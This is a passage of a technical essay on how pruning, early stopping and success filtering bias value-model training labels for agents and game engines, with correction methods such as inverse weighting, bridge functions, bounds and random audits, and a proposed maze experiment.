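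Physicists use this kind of random pruning, called Russian roulette, in particle simulations. When a particle is unlikely to matter to the result, the program ends its path with some probability and, if the particle survives, increases its weight. *Markov Chain Truncation for Doubly-Intractable Inference* (2016) traces the technique to physics publications from 1975 onward.

Statisticians use the same method to estimate long sums without computing every term. *On Russian Roulette Estimates for Bayesian Inference with Doubly-Intractable Likelihoods* (2013) gives the general form, in which the program stops at a random point and divides each term it reaches by the probability of getting that far. A term that appears a fifth of the time counts five times as much when it does, so the estimate is correct on average.

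For an agent, the terms can be the changes in the value model's prediction. If $\hat v_t$ is the prediction after step $t$, $p_t$ is the probability of reaching that step without being stopped and $N$ is the last step reached, the label is

$$\hat v_0+\sum_{t=1}^{N}\frac{\hat v_t-\hat v_{t-1}}{p_t},$$

with the real outcome in place of the final prediction if the run finishes. Suppose the prediction is 0.3 at R and falls to 0.1 after a warning, and the monitor then stops the run with probability 0.8. A stopped run gives R a label of 0.1. A run that continues and fails gives −0.4, and one that continues and succeeds gives 4.6. These average 0.1, the correct value for warned runs. The labels are the same as in the doubly robust formula, and they show why single labels can be so noisy. A network trained on squared error can use them, but a training method that expects probabilities between 0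 and 1 can't.

*Unbiased Bayesian Inference for Population Markov Jump Processes via Random Truncations* (2015) warns that a related method, which computes only one randomly chosen term, can have infinite variance. A pass-or-fail run without intermediate predictions is similar, since its only nonzero term comes at the end.

*PS-PPO* (2026) trains a language model on the steps of each solution up to a random cut-off and divides each step's contribution by the probability of including it. The proof that this preserves the average update treats the solutions as fixed and only the cut-off as random. The correction therefore applies to policy updates and doesn't fill in unknown outcomes.

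*Sequential Monte Carlo* advances a population of partial runs together, and at intervals it prunes some and copies others. Suppose 1,000 runs from R reach the point where half of them show a warning, and the program copies each in proportion to its predicted value, which is 0.1 with a warning and 0.5 without. On average, 167 warned runs and 833 unwarned ones continue, with 16.7 and 416.7 expected successes. The program compensates by giving them weights of 3 and 0.6, so the expected total is still 16.7 × 3 + 416.7 × 0.6 = 300 successes for 1,000 starting runs.

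*Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this method for language-model training in which one policy generates the text and a different one learns from it. Multiplying a ratio for every token proved impractical in preliminary experiments. For resampling, the paper gives a bound on the variance that grows additively with length instead of multiplicatively, under assumptions about stability and the number of partial runs.

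Copying an agent's environment may be harder than copying text. A pipeline can duplicate a test database from a snapshot, but it can't duplicate a live database and the customers who use it.

### Reweighting in GRPO

*Unbiased Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Group-Based Policy Optimization* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents DPPO, a clear example of compensated pruning for language models. DPPO speeds up GRPO by skipping some problems and leaving some solutions out of the training update.

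GRPO gives each solution an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. DPPO always trains on solutions whose advantage is larger in size than the group's mean absolute advantage. It drops the others with probability $r$. If $P(o)$ is the probability of dropping solution $o$ and $C$ is the share of solutions that survive, the surviving solutions follow the distribution

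$$\tilde\pi(o)=\frac{(1-P(o))\,\pi(o)}{C},\qquad\text{so the weight is}\qquad \frac{\pi(o)}{\tilde\pi(o)}=\frac{C}{1-P(o)}.$$

If half of the solutions are candidates for pruning and $r$ is 0.9, then 55% of all solutions survive. Surviving candidates get a weight of 5.5 and the other solutions get 0.55, so the weighted update has the same average as it would without pruning. The proof leaves out standard GRPO's limit on the size of updates and its penalty for moving away from the original model.

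The advantage depends on the reward, so these keep probabilities depend on the outcome itself, which would normally mean the data are missing not at random. The correction still works because the software scores every solution before it prunes any, so it can calculate each keep probability exactly. The same correction could remove the bias from a success filter if the pipeline kept one failure in ten at random and gave each of them a weight of 10.

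DPPO also computes the group averages before it drops any solutions, so this pruning doesn't distort them. But the pruning only saves computation in the training update, since the language model has already written the solutions. To save computation during generation as well, DPPO skips some problems entirely. It ranks problems by their mean absolute advantage the last time the model tried them, and drops each one in the bottom half with a set probability.

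A skipped problem produces no new score, so DPPO keeps the old one. Stale scores don't bias the update as long as problems are pruned with known probabilities, because the scores affect only which problems are eligible for pruning. They would be poor value labels, however. With a pruning probability of 0.9, a problem that stayed in the bottom half would have a 23% chance of being skipped in all 14 passes through the data after the first, while the policy kept changing.

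Zhu and colleagues tested pruning probabilities from 0.3 to 0.9. The table gives results for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on the MATH dataset, with the same pruning probability for problems and solutions.

| Pruning probability | Speed relative to GRPO | Accuracy on MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (GRPO) | 1.00 | 77.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.36 | 77.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 78.10 |
| 0.7 | 2.03 | 79.98 |
| 0.9 | 2.37 | 80.15 |

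The most heavily pruned version of DPPO averaged 36.8% across six mathematics tests, compared with 33.4% for GRPO. Half of that lead comes from a single 30-question exam. GRESO and CPPO, two pruning methods without compensating weights, averaged 35.1% and 31.6%.

These are good results for a training method, but they are weak evidence that the weights remove bias. If DPPO reproduced GRPO's average update exactly, accuracy would have no obvious reason to rise by three points. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gain to concentrating on problems where the model is uncertain, but correct weights should cancel that change of emphasis on average. They didn't test the same pruning rule without the weights, and the comparisons with GRESO and CPPO don't isolate the weights' effect because those methods use different pruning rules.

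The published algorithm also doesn't match the proof, because it drops a fixed number of candidates, rounded down, and doesn't specify that it picks them at random. Training used only five solutions per problem. If one succeeds and four fail, the four failures are the candidates, and a pruning probability of 0.9 removes three of them. One in four survives, but the weight is based on a survival rate of one in ten, so the failures count 2.5 times as much as they should.

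The weights also don't remove the extra noise. Zhu and colleagues calculate that skipping problems raises their bound on the variation between solutions to the same problem by a factor of about 1.4 when the pruning probability is 0.7, and 3.0 when it is 0.9.

DPPO uses weights to correct the policy's updates and has no value model, but a value model would need the weights too. The average reward during DPPO's training fell as pruning increased, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the removal of problems the model had already mastered. A value model trained on the remaining problems without weights would learn that lower average.

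### Where the weights run out

No weight can represent a kind of run that never finishes. *Search More, Think Less* (2026), for example, describes weighting runs to correct a small mismatch between the software that generates text and the software that trains the model. It also describes deleting failed runs that are too long or reach the turn limit, and runs that fail because of server errors. The weights can correct the mismatch among the remaining runs, but they can't restore the failures at the turn limit.

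Unrecorded causes are harder to notice because the arithmetic still produces an answer. Suppose an engineer picks the 100 warned runs that continue, instead of a lottery, and uses customer reports missing from the log to find 40 of the 50 that would succeed. The logged keep probability for warned runs is still 0.2, so the weighted label is (40 × 5 + 250)/1,000 = 0.45. This is closer to the true 0.30 than the unweighted 0.48, but it is still 0.15 too high.

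#### Using later clues

One remedy is a shadow variable, which Wang and colleagues use for their dropout weights. They cite a proof that without such extra information, an analyst can't identify the dropout model from the data, even knowing its mathematical form. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, Wei, Qu and Miao (2026) use the next state as the shadow variable, so they don't need to find a separate one.

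Suppose all runs from R finish, but the program that checks the database often crashes when the data are damaged. Whether an outcome is missing then depends on the outcome itself. For every run, however, the log records whether customer orders were flowing normally an hour later. Among the runs with a recorded outcome, orders were flowing normally after 90% of successes and 30% of failures.

Wei and colleagues convert the next state into a substitute reward using a *bridge function*, $b$, which has to average the true reward:

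$$E[b(s,a,s')\mid r,s,a]=r.$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $s'$ is the next state. In the example, $b$ must average 1 after successes and 0 after failures. The solution is $b$ = 7/6 when orders flow normally and $b$ = −1/2 when they don't. Of 1,000 runs, 480 have normal orders and 520 don't, so the average of $b$ is (480 × 7/6 − 520 × 1/2)/1,000 = 0.30. The calculation does not use the probability of a crash.

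This method requires that crashes depend on the order flow only through the outcome, and that every kind of outcome has some chance of being recorded. The order flow must also be a strong clue to the outcome. If orders flowed normally after 60% of successes and 50% of failures, the substitute rewards would be 5 and −5, and small errors in those percentages would produce large errors in the label.

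Wei and colleagues tested the method on records of 13,943 sepsis patients over ten four-hour steps. They deleted some of the rewards, making those for good outcomes less likely to be deleted. The policy they evaluated lowers treatment doses after a missing outcome, so its reference value changes with the share of rewards deleted.

| Rewards deleted | Reference value from all rewards | Bridge function | Inverse weighting | Missing rewards ignored | Missing rewards predicted by regression |
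|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.94 | 2.99 | 4.15 | 4.54 | 6.22 |
| 40% | 2.81 | 3.39 | 5.58 | 5.81 | 9.55 |
| 60% | 2.46 | 3.81 | 7.10 | 7.33 | 13.17 |
| 80% | 2.32 | 4.98 | 11.91 | 11.76 | 20.02 |

The bridge function was by far the most accurate, but its estimate was still more than twice the reference value when 80% of rewards were missing. The reported standard error was only 0.03, which did not reflect the size of this overestimate. Predicting the missing rewards from the recorded ones gave worse results than ignoring the missing ones.

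The method doesn't transfer directly to pruning, because a pruned run has no next state, whereas a patient's next state is recorded even when the reward isn't. The method suits runs that finished but whose outcomes are missing, including those that a faulty checker failed to score.

#### Settling for a range

If nothing is known about the stopped runs, the data can still set limits on the value. All of them might have failed, or all might have succeeded:

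$$P(K=1,Y=1)\;\le\;V\;\le\;P(K=1,Y=1)+P(K=0).$$

With 260 successes, 340 failures and 400 stopped runs, R's value is between 0.26 and 0.66. The width of the range equals the share of runs stopped, so collecting more data in the same way doesn't narrow it. An agent that consults a person when the value is below 0.5 can't use this range to decide whether to do so.

Assumptions about the stopped runs narrow the range. If stopped runs would have succeeded no more often than finished ones, the upper limit falls to 0.43, and the agent should ask. Warned runs that the monitor let finish succeeded 10% of the time. If the warned runs it stopped would have succeeded no more often than that, the limit falls to 0.30.

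A *sensitivity analysis* varies the assumption gradually. For instance, if the odds of success for warned runs that were stopped are between half and twice the odds for those that finished, R's value is between 0.28 and 0.33. Only knowledge of the monitor can justify the factor of two. Wei and colleagues suggest adding such an analysis to their method but leave it for future work.

#### Pessimistic values

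Pessimistic value learning gives the agent a deliberately low estimate instead of a range. A simple version subtracts two standard errors from each label. With 990 runs from S and 10 from R, the label for S falls from 0.80 to about 0.77, and the label for R falls from 0.30 to 0.01. The agent then avoids states whose good results may be due to luck. Wei and colleagues note that pessimistic methods for learning from fixed data need close to the theoretical minimum amount of data.

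A penalty for small samples doesn't correct selection, however. When the pipeline drops the runs that its monitor stops, R's label is 0.49. After 10,000 finished runs, two standard errors come to only 0.01, so the "pessimistic" label is 0.48. To protect against pruning, the penalty must also count the stopped runs. The strictest version counts every stopped run as a failure, which gives R a label of 0.27, the lower end of its worst-case range.

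Penalizing the values of rare states makes good but unfamiliar states look bad. Segan and colleagues' results for rare hero combinations suggest that values in sparse data aren't always too high, so the penalty can introduce an error where there was none. If the same pessimistic values are used to guide further exploration, they also strengthen the hot stove effect.

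## How can the bias be measured and reduced while data are collected?

A developer can check a pruning rule by letting a random share of flagged runs continue. The pipeline logs where the rule would have stopped each run and what label it would have assigned, then compares that label with the real outcome.

Suppose the database agent makes 10,000 runs from R, and the monitor again flags 60% of the failing runs and 10% of the successful ones, or 4,500 in all. The pipeline continues one in ten of the flagged runs, and about 30 of those 450 (6.7%) succeed. R's label returns to 0.30 if the pipeline's predictions for the stopped runs also average 6.7%.

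This audit gives back about a tenth of the computation that pruning saves. It also restores coverage, because every flagged run now has a keep probability of at least 0.1, so inverse weighting works even if the monitor uses a hard threshold. (The runs that Precog-RM always completes could serve the same purpose.)

The lottery should take place once per run. If the monitor drew again at every check, a run flagged at five checks in a row would have one chance in 100,000 of finishing. Engineers also shouldn't choose which flagged runs continue, since they would probably choose the ones that looked promising.

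### Resignation in Go

DeepMind ran an audit of this kind on AlphaGo Zero. The program resigned when its estimates for the current position and the best next move both fell below a threshold. In 10% of self-play games, the developers turned resignation off and let the game finish to measure how often the program would have resigned a game it could have won. The software set the threshold automatically to keep these false resignations below 5%. About 2,500 of the 25,000 games in each round of training ran without resignation.

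If the 5% is a share of resigned games, then resigning replaces an average win probability of at most 0.05 with 0. This error is small on average, but it could be much larger for some kinds of position.

The denominator matters when comparing such figures. In the database example, the monitor wrongly stops 3% of all runs, which is 6.7% of stopped runs and 10% of successful runs. Only the 6.7% can be used in place of the missing outcomes. This makes the 2.7% that Li and colleagues report for *ESPO* hard to interpret.

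KataGo, which plays every training game to the end, avoids the problem. Once the losing side's estimated chance of winning has been under 5% for five turns in a row, the program searches fewer positions per move so that the game finishes sooner. Wu reports that this takes only slightly more computation than resigning and removes the need to monitor false resignations. The outcomes come from slightly weaker play because both sides search less. KataGo still resigns in the test games that decide whether a new network replaces the old one.

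Developers of language-model agents now have many stopping rules to audit. *StopLoss* (2026) trains agents to predict failure and stop early, and it lists other rules that use a model's internal activity, the probabilities of its chosen words or the visible record of the run. Any of these rules could bias a value model trained on the runs that remain.

### How many runs to continue

If the true rate of false stops is $p$ and the developer wants to know it to within $d$ at 95% confidence, the number of continued runs is about

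$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}.$$

Estimating a rate of 5% to within one percentage point takes 1,825 runs that cross the threshold and are then continued. AlphaGo Zero's 2,500 games per round would be enough if nearly all of them crossed the threshold at some point. The database pipeline would need about 40,000 runs from R, because it flags 45% of them and continues a tenth of those it flags.

A separate estimate for each of ten kinds of risky state would take ten times as many continued runs, or about 18,000. Runs of the same task also tend to succeed or fail together, which makes each one less informative. With eight continued runs per task and a correlation of 0.2 between their outcomes, the required number is 2.4 times as large.

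A rough check needs far fewer runs. If 59 continued runs all fail, the false-stop rate is at most 5%, with 95% confidence. But the agent changes during training, so an old audit may not apply to the current agent.

### Errors that an average hides

Suppose the monitor stops 40,000 runs, of which 200 had a half-applied change to the live database. It was wrong to stop half of those 200, because the agent often repairs the damage, but only 2% of the others. The overall false-stop rate is 2.2%, below a limit of 5%. A random audit of 1,825 runs would include only about nine half-applied changes, too few to estimate reliably how often the monitor is wrong about them.

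The solution is to continue more of the rare runs and then correct for having done so. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for dividing up a sample, called Neyman allocation, which Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Variance-Optimal State Resampling for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, apply to language-model training. Under simplifying assumptions, they show that training updates are least noisy when the software samples each state in proportion to

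$$d(s)\,\sigma(s),$$

where $d(s)$ is how often the agent visits the state and $\sigma(s)$ is the standard deviation of the outcomes from it.

This formula is a poor choice for the audit. It is designed to estimate the overall average precisely, and half-applied changes barely affect that average, so it would assign them only 32 of the 1,825 continued runs. If an error about a half-applied change matters 100 times as much as any other, the developer can multiply that group's share by 100. The formula then assigns nearly two-thirds of the audit to half-applied changes, which is more than the 200 available, so the pipeline should continue all 200 and 1,625 of the others.

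About 100 of the rare runs and 32 or 33 of the others would then succeed. The raw success rate is 7.3%, which overstates the overall problem because the audit deliberately oversamples rare runs. Each of the other runs represents 24.5 stopped runs, and weighting them accordingly brings the estimate back to 2.2%. The developer also learns that the rule is wrong about 50% of the time for half-applied changes, with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points.

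Neyman allocation can also miss rare failures. If 20 runs from a state all succeed, their measured standard deviation is zero, and the formula allocates no more runs to that state, even if the agent destroys the customer records in 2% of runs from it. Wang and colleagues note that mixing in some ordinary sampling keeps such states in the data. An audit can do the same by setting a minimum number of runs for every kind of state.

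### Continuing dangerous runs

Playing on in a lost game of Go only uses computation, but a flagged run on a live database may be about to delete customer records. Continuing that run requires a simulator or a sandbox, an isolated copy where mistakes can't affect anyone. The pipeline could restore a snapshot of the database, replay recorded customer traffic and let the agent carry on.

The outcome then describes what happened in the sandbox, where actions may cause fewer problems than in the real system. For example, recorded customers don't resubmit an order when the page freezes. If a flagged run can't be reproduced safely, its outcome stays unknown and the developer can only give a range for the state's value.

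Continuing a run many times from the same point measures the value of that point directly. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) does this with failed runs by coding agents, to find where each went wrong. In 60 runs, the decisive step came a median of 27% of the way through, which suggests that early stopping could save a lot of computation. But nine of the runs still had some chance of success until the last step, and 24 showed no explicit sign of failure after the agent's first edit, so a monitor that relies on error messages would miss them. The measured values are also rough, since those at the start of each run are based on eight continuations, with a standard error of up to 0.18.

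### Starting from stored states

An audit of a state can only continue runs that reach it. If the agent rarely reaches the state R, the pipeline can store R and start new runs from it. The new labels are unbiased for R as long as the stored state is complete, the runs finish and the right policy chooses the actions.

In 5% of games, KataGo returns to an early position, plays the best of several randomly chosen moves and continues to the end, so unusual openings get real outcomes.

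In *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, Trudeau and Bowling (2023) extend the idea with Go-Exploit, a version of AlphaZero that starts many of its games from positions drawn at random from an archive and the rest from the normal opening position. Each game then proceeds as in AlphaZero. Two variants of Go-Exploit archive positions from the games, and two others archive positions that the search considered, including ones that no game reached, which would otherwise have no outcome labels.

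The researchers trained each version 30 times on Connect Four and on 9×9 Go. The table shows results at the end of training. The value error is the average squared difference between the network's prediction and the game's result, over positions from games that began at the normal opening position.

| Stored positions | Wins against AlphaZero, Connect Four (%) | Wins against AlphaZero, Go (%) | Value error, Connect Four | Value error, Go |
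|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (AlphaZero) | – | – | 0.196 | 0.293 |
| All played positions | 64.3 | 64.1 | 0.161 | 0.227 |
| Recent played positions | 59.3 | 65.5 | 0.164 | 0.223 |
| Sample of all searched positions | 60.3 | 67.0 | 0.170 | 0.214 |
| Recent searched positions | 63.2 | 65.2 | 0.151 | 0.241 |

Go-Exploit's predictions were better than AlphaZero's, even though AlphaZero had trained entirely on games from the normal opening. Trudeau and Bowling suggest this is because Go-Exploit saw more distinct positions, especially late in the game, and because its shorter games produced about twice as many independent results for the same amount of training data. The experiment doesn't separate these effects.

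The comparison also isn't entirely fair, because each program was tested on its own games. In Go, most versions of Go-Exploit played fewer random moves than AlphaZero, which makes results easier to predict. But in Connect Four, the version that stored recently searched positions used the same exploration settings as AlphaZero and still had the lowest error. Squared error doesn't show whether the remaining wrong predictions were too high or too low.

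Go-Exploit isn't designed to find rare positions. Its archive can hold many copies of the same position, so a random draw is more likely to pick a common one. A pipeline that wanted more labels for rare risky states would have to remove the duplicates or draw rare states more often.

#### Restarts for language agents

Wang and colleagues apply a similar method to language agents in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and BabyAI, where an agent follows instructions in a grid of rooms. They also use it for mathematics problems. Their system stores partial runs and starts new groups of runs from them, favouring points where the outcome seems most uncertain. It beat GRPO on most tests while generating fewer tokens per update.

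To judge uncertainty without extra runs, the system estimates the chance of success at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way through a stored run as

$$\hat p=(1-\alpha)\,p_0+\alpha,$$

where $p_0$ is the success rate from the start of the task. It then favours states with a high $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$. If the agent succeeds 20% of the time from the start, the estimate passes 0.5 a little over a third of the way through, so the system restarts most often from around there.

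The estimate always climbs to 1 because the system stores only runs that succeeded. Wang and colleagues made this choice to save computation, after finding that long partial runs that ended in failure often led only to more failures. It suits their purpose of improving a policy, but it would be a bad way to collect value labels. On each visit, R has a 30% chance of entering the archive and S an 80% chance. A state that the agent survives one time in twenty would hardly ever get a restart.

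*Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) describes long-running agents that can return to saved checkpoints, including states they reached by failing. This adds data from states that a success filter leaves out. However, the agent itself requests the return, so labels from these runs, like those from the runs the monitor rescued, describe an agent that can go back.

### Letting another agent finish

Liu and Qian (2026) restart runs for a different purpose in *Reach or Solve?*, letting one version of an agent act up to a certain point and then having another continue from an exact copy of the situation. Their household tasks take place in a text-based simulation, so they can recreate a state by resetting the task and repeating the recorded actions. They check that every observation matches the original.

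From 115 states that were exactly two actions from success, an agent trained only on demonstrations finished the task 56.5% of the time. After further training by reinforcement learning, it finished 95.7% of the time from the same states. A value label can therefore be wrong by 39 percentage points just because it came from an earlier version of the agent.

The study also shows that dropping runs can change the sign of an estimate. When the reinforcement-learning version took over for the last two actions, success rose by 6.7 points if the demonstration-trained version had played the earlier part, and by 30.8 points if the reinforcement-learning version had. The difference is about 24 points when runs that never got within two actions of success count as failures. When Liu and Qian dropped those runs, the difference became −12.6 points. That estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval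 from −45.8 to 22.7, because the demonstration-trained version had reached a suitable state in only 16 of 120 runs.

These handoffs are an evaluation method, but a pipeline could also use them to collect labels for training a value model. The training agent would explore with its usual search and pruning. From each state of interest, the agent the owners plan to deploy would then finish the task several times without pruning. The average outcome would estimate the state's value under the target policy without importance weights.

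### What "bias-resistant" training corrects

In *CARTS*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) train what they call a bias-resistant value function for a theorem-proving system. A language model proposes the next step of a proof, and the value function helps a tree search decide which steps to pursue. The method addresses problems with how developers usually build the training data, rather than bias from pruning.

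The usual approach takes the step from an existing proof as a good example and treats the language model's other suggestions as bad ones. Some of those suggestions would also have led to a proof, and the bad examples greatly outnumber the good ones. Yang and colleagues discard a supposedly bad step if it leads to nearly the same state as the good step. They then train the value model on pairs, using

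$$P(\text{good step preferred})=\frac{e^{V_{\text{good}}}}{e^{V_{\text{good}}}+e^{V_{\text{bad}}}}.$$

The search averages the model's score with the share of proposed steps that the proof checker accepts. This is meant to help on theorems unlike those in the training data.

In tests with three language models, training on pairs gave 76% to 78% accuracy, compared with 63% to 67% for training on single examples. Part of the gap may be because picking the better of two steps is easier than judging each step alone. On proofs from a different source, the figures were about 55% and 51%, close to guessing. On a set of 244 theorems, adding the new value function to an ordinary tree search changed the proof rate by between −0.4 and +1.3 percentage points, or at most three theorems.

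Training on pairs can't correct overconfidence. Adding 5 to both scores leaves the probability in the formula unchanged, so the scores can rank steps but don't measure how likely a proof is to succeed. The method also doesn't recover outcomes that the search never observed. A random audit could help recover them by trying to finish proofs from a sample of the steps labeled bad.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect

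To find out what pruning does to a value model, researchers need a task where they can calculate the true values, such as a small maze. Wang and colleagues use a maze with 49 squares, where they can compute exactly how often the agent visits each square and how much the outcomes vary. For a fixed policy, the Bellman equation gives the true chance of success from every square.

The experiment would compare no pruning, pruning at a fixed threshold, and random pruning with known keep probabilities. Each condition would include some networks trained on all finished runs and others trained only on successes. A further version could keep all successes and one failure in ten.

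The earlier warning example shows what labels to expect for R. Fixed pruning stops every run with a warning, random pruning stops 80% of them, and the pipeline drops the stopped runs.

| Pruning | All finished runs | Successes only | Successes and one failure in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Fixed threshold | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Random, no weights | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
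| Random, with weights | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The labels can be calculated, but only an experiment can show what a network trained on them predicts, especially in squares it has rarely seen. The main measure should be the signed error, which is the prediction minus the true value.

Risky states are often also rare, so the experiment has to vary risk and rarity separately. A random door near the start could lead to a dangerous room in half the runs of one maze and 1% of the runs of another. The room's true value would be the same in both, so any difference in error would come from how often the agent went there. Researchers could vary the penalty for failure in the same way and report the error in terms of that penalty as well as in probability.

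Pruning also changes how many outcomes the network trains on, so two comparisons should be run. The first should give every network the same number of finished runs, to isolate the bias. The second should give every network the same amount of computation, to show whether pruning is worthwhile. If networks trained without pruning overrate the rare dangerous room as much as those trained with it, the cause is scarce data.

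Each version needs many training runs because predictions for rare states vary from one network to the next. If that variation has a standard deviation of 0.10, training about 63 networks per version gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 between two versions. Using small networks in a small maze makes this many runs practical.

In a second stage, researchers could use each value model to select which runs to prune in the next round, to test whether early errors grow. They could then repeat the comparison with language agents in a simulated household, estimating the true value of each test state by finishing many runs from it. With 400 runs per state, the standard error would be at most 0.025.
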